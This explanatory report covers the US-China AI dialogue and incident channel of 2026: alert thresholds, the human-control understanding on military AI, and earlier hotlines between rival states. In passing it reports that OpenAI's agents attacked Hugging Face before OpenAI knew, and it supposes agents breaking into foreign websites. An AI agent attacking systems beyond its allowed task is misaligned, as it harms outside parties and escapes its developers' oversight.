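Besides fallbacks, which help after an attack, there are incident channels, which are meant to prevent a misunderstanding from causing another. The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

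The agreement was modest. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

On 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let the US and China alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

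These details matter because a government cannot report an incident it does not know about, and even OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks an agent breaking into foreign websites would be likely to trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce more warnings but also reveal more about each side's AI projects.

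When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also discussed military AI. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither government has published rules or a way to check compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The understanding at least covers more than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, 2024).

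Earlier hotlines and agreements between rival states suggest that such measures can help but often fail when relations are bad. In 2013, the US and Russia agreed to use their nuclear-risk communication link for cyber incidents too. The US used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. No serious attack on vote counting followed, but nobody can tell whether the warning prevented one. In 2015, China and the US agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye reported fewer Chinese intrusions the next year, but the decline had begun in 2014. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

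The Chinese and US militaries' crisis communication group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and officers from both sides discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Officials who already know each other may find it easier to explain an accident, though such meetings don't show that anyone would answer a call during a crisis.

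The US and Chinese governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. After the attack on Hugging Face, these requirements would have to cover the pre-release tests themselves.
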